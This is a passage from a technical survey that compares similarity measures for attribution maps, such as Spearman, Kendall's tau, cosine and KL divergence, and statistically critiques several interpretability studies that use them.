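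The number of scores used to be a barrier. Blondel and colleagues tested two earlier methods that compare all pairs of scores. With training batches of 128, one ran out of memory at 1,000 scores and the other at 2,500. Blondel and colleagues' own method takes time proportional to d log d and memory proportional to d, where d is the number of scores. Paulus and colleagues timed six methods of soft sorting, a closely related operation, on 4,096 numbers. The fastest took one millisecond, about four times as long as ordinary sorting.

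A simpler option is to train on pairs. *Differentiable Low-computation Global Correlation Loss for Monotonicity Evaluation in Quality Assessment* (2025) describes losses that add a penalty for each pair whose predicted difference does not fit the true one. The number of pairs again grows with the square of d. The option that takes the least compute is to train with a smooth measure instead of ranks, as *Influcoder* does with Pearson correlation.

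Wang and Kong use cosine in place of Kendall's tau and support the choice with a theorem about a random positive map Y and two non-negative maps X and X′. If X can be turned into X′ through a series of steps that each swap two scores or shrink one, and no step raises the cosine with Y, then the expected tau between X and Y is at least as high as that between X′ and Y.

The theorem holds on average over Y, so it need not hold for a given pair of maps. In the six-feature example, C has a higher cosine similarity with A than D does, but a lower Kendall's tau. The theorem also assumes that the series of steps exists. In simulations with up to ten features, Wang and Kong found one at least 80% of the time. The theorem does not cover signed maps, although the formula for their loss applies cosine similarity to Integrated Gradients without taking absolute values.

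In the experiments, they trained networks on three image datasets, attacked the explanations, and measured Kendall's tau between the maps from before and after the attack. TRADES is an existing training method that makes a network's predictions resistant to small, deliberately misleading changes in the input.

| Training | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
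| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| TRADES | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| TRADES with a Pearson loss | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| TRADES with a cosine loss | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The cosine loss more than doubled tau on the first two datasets and barely raised it on the third. Combined with a different training method, it lowered tau on the digits from 0.18 to 0.16, so the paper's statement that it improves on every baseline is too strong. Its advantage over the Pearson loss is harder to interpret because the method that uses the Pearson loss, as originally defined, also generates its misleading training images differently, which could account for part of the gap.

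### The measures side by side

The table assumes sum normalisation for KL divergence and earth mover's distance. "Position" means that a near miss scores better than a distant one, and "chance value" is the average score for unrelated maps without shared zeros.

| Measure | Scale of the scores | Order or size | Sign | Position | Zeros | Chance value | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
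| KL divergence | Ignored | Size | Lost | No | Penalty set by the smoothing constant | Varies, 1/k for Gamma scores | Yes |
| Spearman | Ignored | Order | Kept | No | Shared zeros inflate it strongly | 0 | With soft ranks |
| Kendall's tau | Ignored | Order | Kept | No | Shared zeros inflate it | 0 | With a substitute |
| Pearson | Ignored | Size | Kept | No | Shared zeros inflate it less | 0 | Yes |
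| Cosine | Ignored | Size | Kept | No | Shared zeros have no effect | 0 if signs balance, k/(k + 1) for Gamma scores | Yes |
| Top-k overlap | Ignored | Order, top k only | Kept if ranking signed scores | No | Shared zeros raise chance overlap | k/d | With a soft version |
| SSIM | Matters | Size | Kept | Barely | Shared empty windows score 1 | Varies | Yes |
| Earth mover's distance | Ignored | Size | Lost | Yes | No special penalty | Varies with image size and smoothness | With a smoothed version, at high cost |

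## Experiments that test similarity measures against one another

The formulas show how the measures differ, but not which one works best on real attribution maps. A few studies have tried to find that out by experiment. Most of them count some result in favour of a measure without saying what result would have counted against it, so their conclusions are weaker than they look.

### A moving spot and growing noise

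Fel and colleagues ran two checks on six candidate distances before choosing Spearman correlation. The candidates were distances based on Spearman correlation, SSIM and the Dice coefficient (the overlap of two regions relative to their average size), along with earth mover's distance, the l1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) and the l2 (Euclidean) distance.

In one check, they moved a spot from one corner of a 32 by 32 image to another in 100 steps and required the distance from the starting map to grow steadily. In the other, they added increasingly strong random noise to a map, 50 times at each strength, and required the distance to grow with the noise.

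All six distances passed both checks, so the choice between them rested on incidental observations. SSIM and l2 varied more between repeats, Dice was unstable for small regions, and earth mover's distance was slow to compute. Fel and colleagues kept Spearman "to stay in line with previous work", although none of these problems applies to l1. The paper doesn't mention that l1 depends on the scale of the scores, which would have been a good reason to reject it.

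The complaint about l2's larger variance is also doubtful, because that variance may only reflect l2's larger scale. For a map of 1,024 pixels and noise of standard deviation σ, the l2 distance averages 32σ and varies by only about 0.7σ, or 2%.

Spearman correlation ignores position, so the moving spot is an odd test for it. If the spot has sharp edges, the distance stops growing once the spot no longer overlaps its starting position. A spot of 5 by 5 pixels, for example, has a correlation of −0.025 with every copy that doesn't overlap it. Spearman does better with a spot that fades gradually across the image, because each pixel's rank then depends on how far it is from the spot. But moving such a spot to the diagonally opposite corner would take the correlation to about −0.9. Because Fel and colleagues ignore the sign of the correlation, their distance would rise to 1 and then fall back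 to about 0.1. They report steady growth, which fits a fading spot that moved along one side of the image, where the correlation falls only to about 0, but Spearman could have failed the test if the spot had taken a different path.

KL divergence was not among the six measures. The paper rejects it elsewhere for comparing two histograms of distances, one between networks that agree and one between networks that don't, but that argument doesn't apply to comparing maps.

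Some of the main results also don't fit the paper's stated method. Its stability score is 1/(1 + average distance), and a distance of 1 minus an absolute correlation can't exceed 1, so the score can't fall below 0.5. But on ImageNet photographs, plain gradients scored 0.40 and SmoothGrad scored 0.36, so the experiments must have used a different distance or formula from the ones in the text.

### Five explanations of one answer

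Admoni and colleagues use far more data to argue for Spearman correlation over cosine similarity. Their Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank holds over 85,000 answers that two LLaMA language models gave to multiple-choice questions, and about 428,000 explanations of those answers. For each question, the model gives an answer and then five explanations, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A similarity measure then compares the answer's attribution map with each explanation's.

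The table shows the results for the larger model on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions. LIG is a version of Integrated Gradients for text.

| Attribution method and measure | Worst of five | Mean | Best of five | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, Spearman | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.318 | 0.267 |
| LIME, cosine | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.010 |
| LIG, Spearman | 0.338 | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.153 |
| LIG, cosine | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.006 |

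Admoni and colleagues infer from the wide gap that Spearman correlation is better at telling good explanations from bad ones, and they use it to select training examples.

But noise also produces a wide gap. The highest and lowest of five random draws from a normal distribution differ by 2.3 standard deviations on average. The paper doesn't give the length of its prompts, but its template with a typical question and answer options comes to roughly 55 to 80 tokens. For unrelated maps of that length, the Spearman correlation has a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.14, so five explanations that differed only by chance would show an average gap of 0.26 to 0.32. The observed gap with LIME, 0.267, is within that range.

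The gap may not be all noise, because the estimate assumes that the five explanation maps have nothing in common with one another. If they share a pattern, chance produces a smaller gap and some of the 0.267 is real. The published numbers aren't enough to tell how much of the gap is noise.

The paper's other evidence has the same weakness. The paper groups explanations by rank (best, second-best and so on), plots their scores, and finds that the groups separate clearly under Spearman. Five random numbers sorted by size would separate too. In the paper's worked example, the best explanation scores 0.25 and the worst 0.08, a gap of about one standard deviation of the difference between two chance correlations.

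Varshney (2026) argues in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* that a similarity between two noisy estimates means little until we know how similar two estimates of the same thing would be, which a researcher can measure by splitting the data in half. The equivalent check, missing here, would be to run LIME twice on the same explanation, since LIME depends on 500 random alterations of the prompt. If the two runs gave scores 0.2 apart, a gap of 0.267 between different explanations could be largely due to random sampling. LIG involves no random sampling, so its gap of 0.153 reflects differences between the maps, though not necessarily in the quality of the explanations.

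The paper attributes the narrow gap under cosine to the measure's sensitivity to the scale of the scores, but cosine ignores overall scale. More likely, the same few tokens have by far the largest scores in all five explanation maps, so all five have almost the same cosine with the answer's map. A gap of 0.01 could still be informative if repeated measurements varied by much less than that.

The two measures also give different results on the main question, whether explanations draw on the same words as answers. With LIG, the average Spearman correlation is 0.42 and the average cosine is 0.02. The answer and explanation maps rank the tokens in a broadly similar order, but the tokens with the largest scores apparently don't match. The instructions, which are the same in every prompt, may account for part of the similar order. Comparing an answer's map with an explanation's map for a different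 question, over the instruction words alone, would show how much they contribute.

### What training on the scores achieved

The better evidence for Spearman comes from an experiment in which Admoni and colleagues trained a model on it. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one text in a pair over the other. Each pair consisted of the best and worst of the five explanations, as ranked by Spearman. If that ranking were pure noise, training on it should not raise the scores on new questions.

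The scores rose after training, so the ranking contained some real information. With LIME, the larger model's mean correlation on unseen ECQA questions rose from 0.182 to 0.206. After the same training, it also rose on two other question sets, from 0.195 to 0.216 on CODAH and from 0.118 to 0.135 on ARC-Challenge, with standard errors of about 0.005.

The gain from training may have been small. The best of five explanations averaged 0.313 before training, so training closed only 18% of the distance from the mean to the best. The trained model also wrote both the answer and the explanation in these results, so the answer's map could change too. When the original model answered and the trained one only explained, the score on CODAH fell to 0.183, although the score on ARC-Challenge still rose, to 0.136.

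Cosine similarity also improved, from 0.081 to 0.097 on ECQA, although the training never used it. The paper takes this as evidence that the model did not exploit quirks of the attribution method, but both measures use the same LIME maps, so a quirk of LIME could raise both.

Changing the attribution method is a stronger test, and the gains disappeared when the method changed. Training on preferences from LIG changed the Spearman scores computed with LIME by at most 0.005, which is within about one standard error. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the two methods capture different kinds of importance. It is equally possible that the training taught the model something specific to one method.

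Their comparison of how LIME and LIG rank the same explanations makes this more worrying. Across 10,880 questions, the two methods picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but with five explanations per question, two random rankings would produce the same 20% and 60% on average. The two methods therefore agree no better than chance on which explanations are most faithful to the answer.

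An outside criterion could help choose between Spearman correlation and cosine similarity, and the paper has one candidate, which is whether the answer was correct. Scores for correct and incorrect answers differ by at most 0.011 under Spearman and 0.010 under cosine, in no consistent direction. This doesn't count against either measure, since a model can explain a wrong answer faithfully, but it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

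### An apparent conflict after randomisation

Cosine similarity can still be useful when its values fall in a narrow range. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) studied a medical image classifier that produces its own attribution map over 196 image patches. Angelakis compared the maps before and after quantisation, which stores a network's weights as low-precision numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and also compared the original maps with those of a network with all its weights randomised.

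| Measure | After quantisation | After randomising all weights | Unrelated maps (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.99996 | 0.963 | 0.96 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | – | 0.0102 | 0.01 |
| Rank correlation | 0.994 | −0.163 | 0 |
| Top-10% overlap | 0.969 | 0.109 | 0.10 |

In the randomised network, the maps seem almost identical by cosine and Jensen-Shannon divergence but unrelated by rank correlation and top-10% overlap. The results differ because the maps come from a softmax and are nearly flat. If scores vary by about 20% around their average, two unrelated maps have a cosine of 0.96. The 20% was chosen to fit the observed cosine, but it also predicts the Jensen-Shannon divergence that Angelakis found, about 0.01. All four results are therefore consistent with maps that are related weakly or not at all.

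Compared with the right chance value, the cosine of 0.963 supports the conclusion that the maps depend on what the network learned. Without that comparison, a reader might conclude that they hardly do. Cosine also separates the quantised network from the randomised one perfectly well, though their values differ by less than 0.04.

The choice of measure often does not change how networks are ranked. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared the attribution maps of five quantised networks with those of their full-precision originals. Pearson correlation, SSIM and top-20% overlap always put the networks in the same order.

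### Which distances match people's choices

Costa, Moura and Alvim (2026), in *How Can One Choose the Best CAM-Based Explainability Method for a CNN*, used human judgement as the criterion. They took 17 photographs of chihuahuas that a standard classifier had recognised correctly, and asked 50 people to draw a box around the dog in each. They added up the boxes to get one human map per photograph. They then computed attribution maps with Grad-CAM and eight related methods, and ranked the nine methods by their distance from the human maps, using 12 distance measures.

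Another 50 people saw the nine attribution maps for each photograph and chose the one that best explained the important parts of the dog. Their votes gave a second ranking of the methods. A distance did well if its ranking was close to the voters', as measured by rank-biased overlap with most of the weight on the top few places.

| Distance | Photographs on which it came closest to the voters |
|---|---|
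| Manhattan (l1) | 6 |
| Pearson correlation | 6 |
| Earth mover's | 5 |
| Cosine | 4 |
| Euclidean (l2) | 4 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 2 |

Ties count for every distance involved. The other distances scored between 0 and 4. Costa and colleagues conclude that Manhattan distance and correlation best resemble human perception, but they report no significance test. With 17 photographs, a count of 6 has a standard error of about 2, so their lead over earth mover's distance and cosine could easily be due to chance. Even Jensen-Shannon's score of 2 is weak evidence against it. The study did not include Spearman correlation or KL divergence.

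The 12 distances give at most ten different rankings. Squared Euclidean distance always gives the same ranking as Euclidean distance, and the study's weighted Jaccard distance always gives the same ranking as its Bray-Curtis distance, B, because it equals 2B/(1 + B).

The voting had a flaw too. Grad-CAM and its variant X-Grad-CAM got identical distance scores on every photograph, and Costa and colleagues suspect a software bug. If the maps were also identical, voters who liked them had to split their votes between the two. Grad-CAM came last with 54 votes, but the two together received 109, enough for fourth place. Such a split would distort the ranking that the study used to judge the distances.

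The larger problem is that no one judged how similar two maps were. People drew boxes around a dog, and other people chose the map they liked best. A distance could measure the similarity of maps very well and still do badly, because a box is a poor stand-in for what the voters wanted to see. A more direct experiment would show people one map, ask which of two others is more like it, and fail any measure whose results regularly differed from their answers.

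### Low agreement between methods for text

Researchers have argued heatedly over using rank correlation to judge attention weights, which language models place on words. Some had argued that because these weights correlated poorly with established attribution methods, they don't explain a model's predictions. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested whether the established methods correlate with one another. They computed Kendall's tau between five methods and attention, using 500 texts from each of five datasets, for an LSTM and for DistilBERT, a small transformer.

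For DistilBERT, tau exceeded 0.29 only for pairs in which one method builds on the other. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate the Shapley value (a feature's average contribution over all orders of adding features), but their tau was between 0.04 and 0.18. Agreement was much higher for the LSTM on single texts, up to 0.97 for one related pair, and lower on tasks that involve two texts.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods. If the established methods disagree with one another, attention's disagreement with them is little reason to fault it. The paper also shows heatmaps of one sentence in which nearly all methods highlight the word "technically", although the average tau is only 0.01. Neely and colleagues also doubt that there is a single ideal ranking that every method should produce.

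Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, defend agreement between attribution methods as a test but reject rank correlation as the way to measure it. They argue that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is wrong. In their example, two methods score the words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Both give "great" by far the highest score but put the six unimportant words in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau is −0.43 even though the Pearson correlation is 0.99.

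They then compared the two measures on real maps. Pearson was higher than tau for every pair of methods that didn't already agree perfectly, and they took this as evidence that tau penalizes trivial differences in order. But tau is normally lower than Pearson. For bivariate normal scores, the Pearson correlation is sin(πτ/2). The next table applies this formula to some of their averages.

| Model and texts | Methods | Tau | Pearson expected from tau | Pearson measured |
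|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, film snippets (SUBJ) | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| LSTM, sentences (SST-2) | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| LSTM, full reviews (IMDb) | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, sentences (SST-2) | Grad-SHAP, Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| DistilBERT, full reviews (IMDb) | Grad-SHAP, Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

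In the first two rows, the formula accounts for nearly all of the difference. The excess is larger for full reviews, which contain many more unimportant words. The argument is probably partly right for these reviews, since noise in the order of weak scores lowers rank correlations more than it lowers Pearson correlation, as it did in *DifFRACT*.

To justify using Pearson correlation, we would need to show that it scores high on maps that should agree and low on maps that shouldn't. Higher scores alone aren't enough, since a useless measure could give every pair of maps a 1. Neely and colleagues also computed Pearson and Spearman correlations and report similar results, so changing the measure did not remove the disagreement in their data.

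The choice of similarity measure does affect other conclusions. Jukić and colleagues tested two training methods that keep a network's internal representations of different words from becoming too alike, and found that both tended to increase agreement between attribution methods. With one of them, conicity, whether agreement rose or fell for the LSTM depended on the measure. On film snippets, average tau fell from 0.52 to 0.48 while Pearson rose from 0.66 to 0.70. On full reviews, tau rose from 0.47 to 0.52 while Pearson fell from 0.72 to 0.64.

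A model can have more than one correct ranking. In the vertical bar example, one map divides up the score and the other lists the model's weights. Both are exact, but their Spearman correlation is 0.80 because they measure different things. Disagreement between two methods shows that one is wrong only if both are trying to measure the same thing. The low tau between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is therefore more troubling than the low tau between LIME and DeepLIFT.

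*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated and many different models fit the data about equally well, no complete ranking of features can be both faithful to an individual model and stable. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable, but only by letting interchangeable features tie. This limit matters most when comparing retrained networks, where a low rank correlation may be unavoidable. The theorem still allows a ranking that is faithful to one trained model, so it doesn't refute the claim that a single model has one correct ranking.

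Neely and colleagues recommend judging explanations by whether they fit human intuition for the task, rather than by agreement. This has the same drawback as comparisons with human gaze, because a correct map can look wrong. A more promising idea is their plan to build artificial data with a single correct ranking and see which attribution methods recover it. To test the similarity measures as well, the data would need several wrong maps whose errors have a known order of seriousness, so that a measure would fail if it ranked them differently.
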